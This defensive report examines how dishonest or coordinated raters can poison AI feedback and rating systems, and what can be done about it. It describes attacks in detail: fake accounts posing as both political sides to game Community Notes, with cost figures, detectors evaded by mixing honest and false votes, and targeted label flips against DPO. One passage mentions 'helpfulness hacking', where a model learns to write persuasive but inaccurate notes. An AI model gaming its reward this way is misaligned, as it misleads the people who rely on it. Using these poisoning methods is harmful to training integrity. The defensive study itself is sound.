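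Hidden test questions are harder to use with customers in an ordinary chat window than on a voting site or with a paid panel. Few customers rate ten answers, and a good test question usually needs an obviously bad answer, which a company won't want to show someone who came for help. Hidden questions also won't expose an attacker who lies about only one product, unless a question happens to be about that product.

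Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how reliable each rater is when the correct answers are unknown. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct. It then estimates how often each rater says "good" when the item is good and when it is bad. These rates make up the rater's confusion matrix. The method then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

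For example, suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers answer A, and the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is. So A has an 80% chance of being the better answer, even though it lost the vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to preference data, estimating the annotators' confusion matrices and the true preferences together.

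The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but members of a coordinated group don't. If five fake accounts outvote three honest users on most of the answers they share, the method starts from the wrong verdicts and treats the fake accounts as the reliable ones. It also needs several people to rate each answer, so a chatbot company would have to show the same answers to many users or group similar answers together.

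### Scoring users as well as single ratings

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju and colleagues at Meta compared ways of filtering out trolls. They trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages from simulated users who each labelled about ten. Half the users were honest, and in the main test the other half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

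All the filters begin the same way. The researchers divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one of them, and use it to predict the labels in the part they held back. They can then remove each label that disagrees with the prediction, remove every label from a user who disagrees too often, or do both. They also tried blending the two kinds of evidence:

trust in a label = α × (probability the model gives that label) + (1 − α) × (average for the user's other labels)

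Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the trust score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, it is 0.40. The operator could then keep the label in the first case and discard it in the second, although the model gives it the same probability in both.

The table shows how often the final model was wrong. The last column covers what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtle unsafe messages and label them all safe.

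| Method | No trolls | Trolls who reverse labels | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Blend the two scores | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove exactly the trolls' data (ideal) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing all of a user's labels worked less well than removing individual labels, because it also discarded good ones. Combining the two methods worked best against ordinary trolls. It found 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of what it removed was good data.

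All these filters did more harm than good against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the subtle messages. The same problem could arise with a hidden trigger or an obscure topic that only attackers rate, because the training data would contain no honest ratings to compare with theirs.

The researchers also tested the blended score on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. It identified bad messages better than a filter that judged each one separately. Because this test covered messages rather than ratings, the evidence on false ratings comes only from the simulation. Trolls probably make up far less than half of users in real channels, which makes the bad labels less damaging but harder to find without flagging honest people.

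### Signs that accounts are working together

An attacker who submits only a few ratings from each account can pass almost any test of a single rater. Testing accounts as a group solves part of this problem. Suppose 60% of users like answers that recommend a certain software library. An account that rates five of these answers and likes them all isn't suspicious, because 8% of honest accounts would do the same by chance. But if 40 accounts have sent the same strange prompt and all 200 of their ratings are likes, chance is not a believable explanation.

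The operator has to group accounts by something other than their ratings. If it collected every account that liked the library and then tested whether they all liked it, every group would look coordinated.

| Signal | What to look for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Bursts of ratings, or dormant accounts that become active together | A new model or a news story |
| Shared prompts | The same unusual wording, or one template with small changes | A viral post or a class assignment |
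| Shared equipment | The same devices, payment cards or networks, or similar email addresses | A family, office or university |
| Shared target | Ratings that all help one model, product or claim | Fans, or a product that really is better |

Castle, a company that sells bot detection, recommends looking for similar email addresses, related devices, shared proxy networks and synchronised activity. It warns that attackers can age a pool of accounts for months, give them normal-looking histories and reuse them for several campaigns. A filter that trusts every old account would miss these accounts.

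Repeated prompts are among the easiest signals to check. In July 2025 Arena strengthened a system that uses hashes, short codes calculated from a text, to count repeated prompts and reduce their influence. Ordinary hashes only match identical texts, so an attacker can avoid a match by having a language model reword each prompt. Comparing prompts by meaning would catch more of the reworded ones, but it would also flag more honest people who ask about the same thing.

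No single link should be enough to connect two accounts. A million raters form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance would still link some 500,000 pairs of strangers. Requiring two or three unrelated links is safer, as is giving more weight to rare ones. Sharing a prompt that only three people have ever sent is better evidence of a connection than sharing "hi".

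Large platforms already look for vote manipulation at scale. Reddit revokes almost two million inauthentic votes a day and uses language models to look for subtle coordination from the moment someone opens an account, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. That total doesn't measure the system's accuracy, because it would include any honest votes that Reddit revoked by mistake.

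These signals also appear in brigading. Separate devices, long and varied account histories, and a post elsewhere asking people to vote all suggest a brigade. The operator then has to decide whether to count organised but sincere votes, which no detector can settle.

### Why most flagged people may be honest

Suppose a channel has 1,000,000 raters, 1,000 of whom are attackers, and a detector flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the honest raters. It flags 900 attackers and 9,990 honest raters, so only about 8% of the people flagged are attackers. Reducing false flags can raise that share much more than catching more attackers can, because even catching all of them would raise it only to about 9%.

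The next table compares ways to do that. For the group tests, it assumes that the operator has sorted everyone into groups of 20, that the attackers fill 50 of these groups, and that a group fails if the detector flags at least five members.

| Procedure | Attackers flagged | Honest people flagged | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Arena's test at α = 10%, with the error rates from its trial | 520 | 39,960 | 1% |
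| Two tests with unrelated errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Two tests, where the second repeats 30% of the first one's false flags | 810 | 2,997 | 21% |
| Groups of 20, with unrelated errors | 1,000 | About 1 | 99.9% |
| Groups of 20, where one honest group in 1,000 fails | 1,000 | About 1,000 | 50% |

The row for Arena's test is only a rough guide because its false flag rate comes from one person out of 25. But it shows why we can't expect a real channel to match Arena's trial, where 13 out of 14 flags were correct. Half the people in that trial were anomalous, compared with one in a thousand here.

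A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two tests that compare raters with the majority will tend to flag the same honest people, such as the Croatian users in the earlier example who disliked bad Croatian answers. A check on devices or payment cards would be a better second test, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. Group tests have the same weakness if the operator forms groups by language or interest, since honest members may then share an unusual view.

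### Attackers who mix honest and false ratings

An attacker can avoid detection by rating honestly most of the time. In pairs like the earlier one, about 10% of people prefer model B. Someone who always lied in favour of B would quickly fail Arena's test, but someone who lied on 20% of votes and was honest on the rest would choose B only 28% of the time. An attacker would have to lie on almost half of 100 votes to reach the test's threshold on average.

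Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Their test calculates how unlikely it is that an honest person would cast a given user's votes, then compares the result with results for simulated honest voters. It could detect an attacker who always voted for a target model and chose at random between the others, but an attacker who used the public ranking to vote like the crowd on the other models easily avoided detection.

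One proposed defence is to publish slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who copies them when voting makes recognisable mistakes. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, but the published scores imply 40%. A vote for B is then 1.5 times as likely to come from someone copying the scores as from an honest voter, and a vote for A is two-thirds as likely. After 50 votes on such pairs, a typical copier's record would be about 58 times as likely under copying as under honest voting. In simulations, adding more noise to the scores made attackers easier to detect but also put more models in the wrong order. That is a serious drawback for a leaderboard, whose purpose is to publish an accurate ranking. The method also fails if the attacker reads the answers and votes honestly on the models they are not targeting.

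Testing topics instead of individual raters is more practical. Suppose established users like 60% of the answers about a software library, but new accounts like 85%. With 1,000 ratings from each group, the gap is about 13 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The operator can then exclude the new accounts' ratings on that topic from training, even if every account looks normal. With 10,000 topics, however, a 5% significance test would produce about 500 false alarms, so the threshold has to be much stricter. A real gap might also come from honest new users who use the product differently.

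Even a detector that careful attackers can evade makes their attacks more expensive, because mixing in honest ratings leaves each account with fewer false ones. In the earlier cost example, 200 accounts submitted 20 false ratings each, and half of the false ratings passed the filters. If each account submitted only four false ratings among its 20 and all of them passed, the attacker would need 500 accounts to get the same number through. Disguising the false ratings this way reduces the number of accounts needed only if the filters would otherwise remove more than 80% of them.

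### Review and action

Human reviewers should see the evidence for a whole group, because a single rating seldom proves anything. In *Chatbot Arena*, graduate students who checked the facts in a sample of comparisons agreed with the crowd's votes 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other only 79% to 90% of the time. Reviewers who know that an account has failed a test may read dishonesty into an ordinary disagreement, so it would help to mix in accounts that passed without telling reviewers which are which.

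The students took three to five minutes per comparison. At four minutes each, checking five comparisons from each of the 10,890 people flagged by the single test would take about 3,600 hours. Doing the same for the 910 people flagged by two unrelated tests would take about 300 hours.

Excluding a rating from training should require less evidence than banning an account. A single wrongful exclusion barely affects the user, but repeated mistakes can silence a minority whose members rate alike. The operator should keep the excluded ratings so that it can reverse the decision.

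Filtering out raters can change the result even when nobody is lying. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Operators should therefore compare the results with and without the excluded ratings before applying a filter, and look closely at any topic where the verdict changes.

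Manipulation needs to be detected quickly when a result has a deadline. Castle describes a song that reached first place on Spotify's US chart in June 2026 while people were betting on it. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth, but the prediction market Kalshi had already settled the bets. There is no public proof that a bettor bought the streams. A leaderboard or training run has the same problem if it uses new votes before the group tests have finished.

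### What companies have disclosed

AI companies have published more about how they use feedback than about how they check who gave it. In its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That assumption is reasonable for most users, but an attacker can exploit it.

Meta has been unusually open about its filters. They helped little with either its heart ratings or the feedback on BlenderBot 3, and only the BlenderBot filter looked for unreliable users.

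Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has described the fastest cycle, in which it turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and can produce a new version of its Composer model every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, the rewards can depend on whether a user keeps an edit or sends a dissatisfied follow-up message, and Cursor tests each version for regressions before deploying it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, also learns from whether users accept or reject its suggestions, and handles more than 400 million requests a day.

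Five hours is too short for tests that depend on weeks of account history, and nobody could review that many interactions by hand. A company working at this speed could train immediately on feedback from established accounts and hold back feedback from new ones until it has tested those accounts. Regression tests are a useful backup, but they can miss a change on a narrow topic they don't cover.

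None of these disclosures is enough to judge how well a company can detect dishonest raters. Outsiders would need to know what share of ratings the company discards, whether it checks groups of accounts as well as single ones, and how often it flags honest raters. They would also need the results of a trial in which staff planted false ratings without telling the filtering team. The same questions apply to Anthropic, Google and xAI.

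## Weighting raters by their record and by agreement across divides

A company that can't tell which raters are dishonest can still limit their influence. It can weight each rater by how well their earlier ratings held up, which is known as rater reputation. It can also use bridging-based ranking, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other, rather than total approval. Determined attackers have ways around both methods.

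### Letting raters earn influence

Resnick and Sami introduced the influence limiter, a reputation system with a mathematical guarantee, in 2007 and summarise its design in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. They borrowed the idea from prediction markets, where traders profit by moving the price towards the right answer.

Suppose a recommender is predicting whether one particular user, the target, will like an item. Each time somebody else rates the item, the prediction changes. When the target finally rates it, the system checks whether each change made the prediction better or worse, and credits or debits the rater who caused it. On the next item, the limiter keeps the harm a rater could do within the total good they have done so far, plus a small starting allowance:

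starting allowance = c / n

Here, n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage it will accept. Each account can do at most c/n of net harm, so n accounts together can do at most c. This guarantee holds no matter how few raters are honest.

For example, an operator that wants to hold 1,000 fake accounts to a total damage of 1 would give each newcomer an allowance of 0.001. Let the error be the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the target likes the item and 0 if not. Suppose the prediction for each new item starts at 50%, and a rating with full influence would move it to 90%. A simple way to respect the limit is to let raters make only a fraction of that move, equal to their allowance, until the allowance reaches 1. A rater who is always right would progress like this:

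| Correct ratings so far | Allowance | The next rating moves the prediction from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 50.04% |
| 10 | 0.029 | 51.1% |
| 15 | 0.149 | 56.0% |
| 20 | 0.671 | 76.8% |
| 22 | 1.093 | 90% |

While the allowance is small, each correct rating multiplies it by about 1.4 and each mistake by about 0.6. Someone who is right 80% of the time would therefore typically need more than 40 ratings to gain full influence. Copying the crowd adds almost nothing to the allowance, because a rating that doesn't change the prediction gets no credit. Resnick and Sami conclude that raters who want as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

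The drawback is that the system ignores useful information from honest newcomers, whose first ten ratings hardly count in the example. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c. In 2008 they also proved that any algorithm with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case. Somebody who rates at random can look like an informed rater until the system has seen many of their ratings, so any limit on random raters' early influence also applies to informed raters.

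Strong protection adds little to a newcomer's wait, because the wait grows with the logarithm of n. Raising n from 1,000 to a million would add only about 20 correct ratings. But no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to discard everything honest raters told it. The operator still has to make accounts cost money. At 26 cents for an American phone check, a million accounts would cost $260,000, so an operator could choose n by estimating what an attacker would spend.

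### Building up a reputation and spending it

The limiter restricts an account's net harm over time, not the harm it can do to one item. In the example, the account has full influence after 22 correct ratings. If it then lies by recommending something the target dislikes, it raises the error by 0.56. A second lie adds 0.26 and a third adds 0.12, because each lie uses up some of the account's allowance. All its lies together can raise the error by at most 1.093, and the account had already lowered it by 1.092.

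By the limiter's measure, this attack achieves almost nothing. But the attacker may consider it a success, because it used influence gained on 22 unimportant items to manipulate an important one. An operator could reduce this problem by giving more weight to errors on important items, so that helpful ratings on trivial items couldn't offset a serious lie.

Resnick and Sami left another attack unsolved. The limiter scores a rating by the immediate change in the prediction, but a false rating can also affect how the recommender interprets the honest ratings that follow. The resulting errors would then be attributed to the honest raters. The attack is easier in a recommender than in a market, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can calculate the later effects.

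A reputation system that simply counts correct ratings is easier to exploit. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, uses such a count as one of its safeguards. Contributors propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. The September 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives this formula:

rater score = (s − 10h) / t

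Here, t is the number of a contributor's eligible ratings, and s is the number of those ratings that matched the note's final verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful. The penalty, h, is the number of times the contributor approved of a note that others overwhelmingly considered abusive. Contributors' ratings count in the final scoring only if they have made at least 10 ratings and have a score of at least 0.66. Those who also write notes must meet minimum standards for the notes' quality. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two-thirds rule.

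Under this formula, a contributor with 100 correct ratings could be wrong 51 times in a row and still have a score of 0.66. The influence limiter would have cut the account off much sooner, because it measures how much harm each rating does.

The programme prevents contributors from building a reputation by copying known results. A rating counts towards a contributor's score only if it comes within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's first verdict. But a rating also doesn't count if the note never gets a verdict, which helps people who want to block notes. Their votes against a good note lower their scores if it is rated Helpful anyway, but not if the votes keep it stuck between Helpful and Not Helpful.

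### How Community Notes measures agreement

Community Notes relies mainly on bridging. Contributors can rate a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the core algorithm fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The overall mean, μ, is the same for every rating. The rater intercept, i_u, is high for people who approve of most notes. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single axis, which the algorithm infers from which raters tend to agree with each other. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's team, reports that this axis typically corresponds to political orientation. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted approval. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that neither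 the rater's generosity nor a shared viewpoint can explain.

X publishes a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitting procedure penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors, so when either a shared viewpoint or real quality could explain a note's support, the algorithm tends to attribute it to the shared viewpoint.

A simplified example shows the effect. Fix the overall mean and every rater's intercept at 0.17, the values that Selvam and colleagues use. A Helpful vote then leaves 0.66 to explain. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on the note intercept works like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If all the votes are Helpful, the algorithm chooses the i_n and f_n that minimise:

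sum over raters of (0.66 − i_n − f_u × f_n)² + 8.97 × i_n² + 1.79 × f_n²

Suppose every rater has a factor of either +0.5 or −0.5.

| Helpful votes | Note intercept | Note factor | Passes both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from one side | 0.28 | 0.71 | No |
| 10 from each side | 0.46 | 0 | Yes |
| 100 from one side and 4 from the other | 0.46 | 0.34 | Yes |

With 100 votes from one side, the algorithm attributes more than half of the support to the raters' viewpoint. Even a million such votes would raise the intercept only to 0.29. When 10 people on each side approve, viewpoint can't explain their agreement, so the algorithm credits the note. The system is vulnerable because, as the last row shows, four votes from the other side raise the intercept higher than any number of votes from the first side could. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to obtain a few accounts that appear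 to belong to the other side.

X adds several rules to this formula. The following settings come from X's March 2025 documentation and the papers by Selvam and colleagues and Laprevotte:

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Note intercept | At least 0.40, or 0.50 if many raters attach critical tags such as "Sources not included or unreliable" |
| Note factor | Between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Support on each side | At least four Helpful ratings from each, and sometimes more |
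| Delay before the note appears | 30 minutes, or up to 180 if a model predicts the note will lose its status |
| Losing Helpful status | In some cases, only if the intercept falls below 0.39 |
| Final status | Locked two weeks after the note's creation |

The inputs to the model that triggers the longer delay also include whether ratings arrived in a burst. In November 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings than the core algorithm requires.

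### Accuracy, delay and unpublished notes

The notes that pass are often good. In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The evidence on that topic is unusually good, so the figure may be lower for breaking news or politics. Other studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

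Most notes never appear, though. X published 10.7% of the notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Meta, which runs a similar programme, publishes about 6%. Truong and colleagues report that X published 8.3% of notes between 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours.

A few very slow notes probably raise that average a lot. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives a median time to a verdict of 6.3 hours for human-written notes and 6.0 hours for AI-written ones. Even six hours is slow on a social network. Historically, about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by the time its note appeared.

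Many of the missing notes have support but too few ratings. Laprevotte used a reconstruction of the core algorithm to examine about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every test except the intercept threshold. A third of them would have passed that too if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in this group got no more ratings from eligible contributors after the first day.

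Because of the penalty on the intercept, a note has to wait until enough people have rated it. In the simplified example, 13 unanimous votes divided almost equally between the sides would not be enough, but 14 would be. This delay protects the system from a few lucky or dishonest early votes, but a note on an obscure subject can fail because hardly anyone saw it.

### Posing as both sides

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam and colleagues studied how one attacker could fake agreement between opponents. A rater's factor depends only on their past ratings, so the attacker can give each account a political identity by rating other people's notes. Accounts from both sides then approve the note the attacker wants to promote.

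To build an identity, the attacker has to know how a person with that viewpoint would rate each note. X publishes its code and ratings, but it releases the ratings 48 hours late, so Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to predict a note's intercept and factor from its text. Each fake account then gives the rating closest to the formula's prediction for its chosen position. For a note with an intercept of 0.2 and a factor of 0.8, the formula predicts a rating of 0.86 from an account positioned at +0.4, which votes Helpful, and 0.22 from an account at −0.4, which votes Not Helpful.

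In a simulation on X's real data, 100 fake accounts each rated 100 notes in this way. They ended up spread across the axis from −0.4 to +0.4. The researchers then calculated how many added ratings would push recent notes above the 0.40 threshold.

| Notes with an intercept below | Share that fewer than 10 ratings could push over, with factors from −0.4 to +0.4 | The same, with factors from −1 to +1 |
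|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The abstract's 10.7% figure requires more extreme accounts than the simulated attacker managed to create, so the 7.0% in the column beside it is the better estimate for this attack. In either case, the attacker could not change the outcome for notes that both sides had clearly rejected.

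The analysis also found that a Not Helpful vote can raise a note's intercept. For example, the note with 100 Helpful votes from raters at +0.5 has an intercept of 0.28, which rises to 0.41 if two raters at +1 vote Not Helpful. Because the most extreme raters on the note's own side dislike it, the formula attributes less of its support to a shared viewpoint and more to the note itself. The rule requiring Helpful votes from both sides would still block this note, but an attacker could combine these Not Helpful votes with a few Helpful votes from the other side.

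Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note would cost $30.50, made up of $3 each for ten phone plans and five cents of labour for each of ten votes. The estimate leaves out the work of building the identities, which would add $50 at 100 ratings per account and five cents per rating, unless the attacker automated it. Accounts also have to be at least six months old. But an attacker could use the same accounts to promote several notes.

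These results apply to the core algorithm without X's other safeguards. X looks for groups of accounts that keep rating the same notes, and rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both measures make reusing accounts riskier for the attacker. The rule requiring four Helpful votes from each side does little against this attack, because the attacker already has accounts on both sides.

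X has since deployed a stronger defence, developed by Selvam and colleagues, and included it in its public code. X asks randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, then recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the original, the note can't be published as Helpful. An attacker can send any number of accounts to a note but can't choose which ones X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors, the attacker would therefore need 100 times as many accounts, raising their cost from $30 to $3,000. The researchers did not test how well the defence works against a real attack.

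### Blocking notes

Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, because the attacker only has to break the agreement between the two sides and can do so without posing as anyone. In the earlier example, a note with 10 Helpful votes from each side had an intercept of 0.46. Three Not Helpful votes from one side would lower it to just under 0.39, which is below even the more lenient threshold for notes that are already public.

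People have already tried this on X. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an account called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging service Telegram to rate a note on one of its X posts as not helpful. The note had become Helpful about three hours after the post, and lost that status after about a day. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 other cases in which this channel or another made similar requests. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign cost the note its Helpful status, since notes can also lose it as honest ratings arrive. But the requests show that brigading is a practical concern for Community Notes, whereas nobody has documented a comparable campaign against a chatbot's ratings.

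Truong and colleagues simulated attacks on the whole system, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Some raters voted against notes that they recognised as helpful. When about 12% of raters did this independently, the algorithm published none of the truly helpful notes. With fewer bad raters, the reputation filter removed most of them. Beyond that point, their votes changed the verdicts used to assess every rater, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable.

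Coordinated raters who targeted only one side's notes needed to make up about 20% of all raters to block all of those notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. In simulations where raters were already polarised or preferred to rate certain kinds of notes, a coordinated group of as few as 5% of raters could block 90% of the targeted notes.

Blocking only a few notes is easier than these percentages make it look, because an attacker can direct every account at the same note. X had about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% would be about 58,000 people. But in Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could promote only 4.0%.

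Changing the publication rule can shift this balance. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if, on eight measures of support and opposition, the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. The note must still qualify after one more strongly negative rating. Adding this rule to X's system would have published 35,945 more notes. Their approval rate among randomly chosen contributors was 85.8%, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had published.

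With the new rule, one account could block only 5.6% of its targets, but five accounts could promote 17.7%. An operator choosing between the two systems therefore has to decide whether wrongly blocking or wrongly promoting content would do more harm. A false note on a famous person's post might be worse than a missing one. In a chatbot's training data, where the public can't see individual ratings, losing many good examples could matter more.

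### Objections to bridging

People on opposing sides can share a mistake, and a confident, well-written note can persuade both that a false claim is accurate. The vaccine study suggests this has been uncommon on that topic, but people wrote nearly all the notes in the period it covers. Li, De and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that a language model rewarded for high ratings might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Bridging can't prevent this, because raters on both sides may lack the same information.

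Truong and colleagues object that a single axis can't represent differences of race, gender, age and class. Two people who are far apart politically may have the same blind spot about a religious minority, and the algorithm would count their agreement as consensus. X's team considered adding more axes, but Selvam and colleagues argue that the algorithm might then bridge differences in writing style or taste in humour instead of meaningful disagreements. That risk is a good reason to test extra axes carefully, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the algorithm still can't treat a minority as a separate side if its disagreements don't follow the main axis.

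Bridging also leaves some true but divisive notes unpublished. Truong and colleagues cite a study which found that on 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes, the notes were never shown to users. The programme's designers deliberately accepted some of these omissions. *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, quotes their original paper on why they preferred precision to recall, meaning they would rather miss good notes than publish bad ones. That makes sense for a label that appears under a post, where a few bad notes could damage the programme's credibility with one side. But it also gives each side something close to a veto, which a group can use to block any accurate note that embarrasses it.

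Some notes are lost because too few people rate them, not because raters disagree. An operator could recover some of these notes by asking more people to rate them, without lowering its standard of agreement.

### Bridging in AI training

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers' AI systems submit Community Notes, which people still rate. It later introduced collaborative notes, which a language model drafts and revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 of these notes. The suggestions made them more helpful, especially when an active contributor had challenged the draft's main claim. But X published collaborative notes less often than notes written entirely by people or entirely by AI, largely because too few people took part.

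Beyond revising individual notes, Li and colleagues propose retraining the model that writes them, using a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would learn to predict how various kinds of contributors would rate a draft. The system would combine these predictions into an expected note intercept and train the language model to write notes that score highly on it. Ordinary reward models learn from everyone's pooled ratings, so a large one-sided campaign can shift their scores. Under RLCF, the formula would attribute most of that campaign's support to the raters' shared viewpoint.

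Accounts that pose as members of both sides could still manipulate the method. The damage would be harder to undo than on Community Notes, because removing the accounts later wouldn't correct a reward model already trained on their ratings. Li and colleagues also worry that a model trained only to raise the predicted score would settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so they suggest also rewarding new approaches.

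Li and colleagues present RLCF as a research direction, and it isn't clear whether any production chatbot trains on a bridging score. A claim that a chatbot was trained with RLCF wouldn't settle the question, because *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on preferences inferred from how often scientists cite papers. Citation counts measure a community's attention, not whether people who usually disagree both approve.

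Other work adopts only part of the Community Notes formula. *PEBS* (2026) corrects reward-model training for differences in how people use a scale from 0 to 100. Like the rater intercept, this stops a harsh rater's 60 from counting as a worse verdict than a generous rater's 70. But it has no factors for viewpoint, so 100 votes from one side would still outweigh 20 spread across both sides.

Meta's experience suggests that an operator can keep requiring agreement across divides while changing how it calculates that agreement. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) explains that the company started with X's algorithm, then moved to a system that measures helpfulness and consensus separately before combining them. Measuring them separately should make it easier to see whether a note failed because people disliked it or because only one side approved.

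Chatbot companies would find bridging harder to use, because the algorithm can't place people on an axis if they rarely rate the same answers. On Community Notes, by contrast, the average note had about 71 ratings by June 2025 and the average rater had made about 115. If a company showed the same answers to many users, it could also make agreement harder to fake by choosing those users at random.

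Bridging is also a poor fit for questions that don't divide people politically. If Croatian speakers clustered at one end of the axis, the formula could wrongly count their approval of a good Croatian answer as partisan support. A company would do better to use bridging for contested public questions, run code to test it, and ask people who speak the language to judge translations.

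## Training methods that tolerate bad ratings

Some false ratings will get past any filter, and most chatbot companies don't have enough shared ratings to use bridging. They can still use training methods that reduce the effect of bad ratings. These methods usually reduce the effect of honest ratings too, even when nobody is attacking.

### Random mistakes and chosen ones

Researchers designed most of the existing methods for random noise, such as an annotator pressing the wrong button. Every label then has the same chance of being wrong, and a company that knows this chance can correct for it on average:

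corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A, but 30% of all labels are wrong, so the error rate ε is 0.30. The recorded share for A is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. Subtracting ε from the recorded share and dividing by 1 − 2ε recovers the true share, (0.62 − 0.30)/0.40 = 0.80. Noise-corrected DPO makes the same adjustment during training.

An attacker concentrates false labels on certain questions. Suppose 30% of all labels are false, and the attacker has cut the share of labels favouring A on one question from 80% to 20%. With ε at 30%, the formula multiplies every departure from an even split by 2.5, including those the attacker created, so it turns 20% into −25%. No model can match a negative share, so training keeps pushing towards B. On a question the attacker left alone, the formula turns 80% into 125%, and the model becomes overconfident.

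Another approach gives less weight to comparisons that the model fits poorly, on the theory that mistakes will conflict with the rest of the data. This can backfire when many false labels agree with each other, because the model starts to fit them and the honest labels lose weight instead.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, tested both approaches on 160,000 comparisons from a Reddit dataset. They flipped 30% of the labels, chosen either at random or with the algorithm from their earlier work on efficient label-flip attacks. They describe this rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far each model's answer probabilities diverged from those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels, where 0 means no difference.

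| Method | No flips | Random flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.289 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 1.079 |
| Less weight on hard comparisons | About 0 | 0.082 | 1.066 |
| Two methods for changes in the mix of data | 0.089 and 0.096 | 0.096 and 0.098 | 0.107 and 0.103 |

The noise correction removed about three quarters of the damage from random flips but made the targeted attack almost four times as damaging. The researchers also gave it the true error rate in every test, which a real company wouldn't know.

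The methods in the last row gave nearly the same result whatever happened to the labels. But even on clean data, they moved the model more than twice as far as random flips moved plain DPO.

### Removing the comparisons that could do the most harm

Yang and colleagues designed two defences against chosen flips. Both use the fact behind the cheapest-flip theory, that with fixed features each flip shifts DPO's gradient by a fixed amount. A company can therefore calculate the size of the shift before training:

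impact of a flip = β × distance between the features of the two answers

Flipping a comparison's label doesn't change this distance, so an attacker can't disguise the comparison that way. Trim-K ranks all comparisons by impact and removes the top K, whether or not their labels are false. K is at least the number of labels the attacker could have flipped.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the top K less weight:

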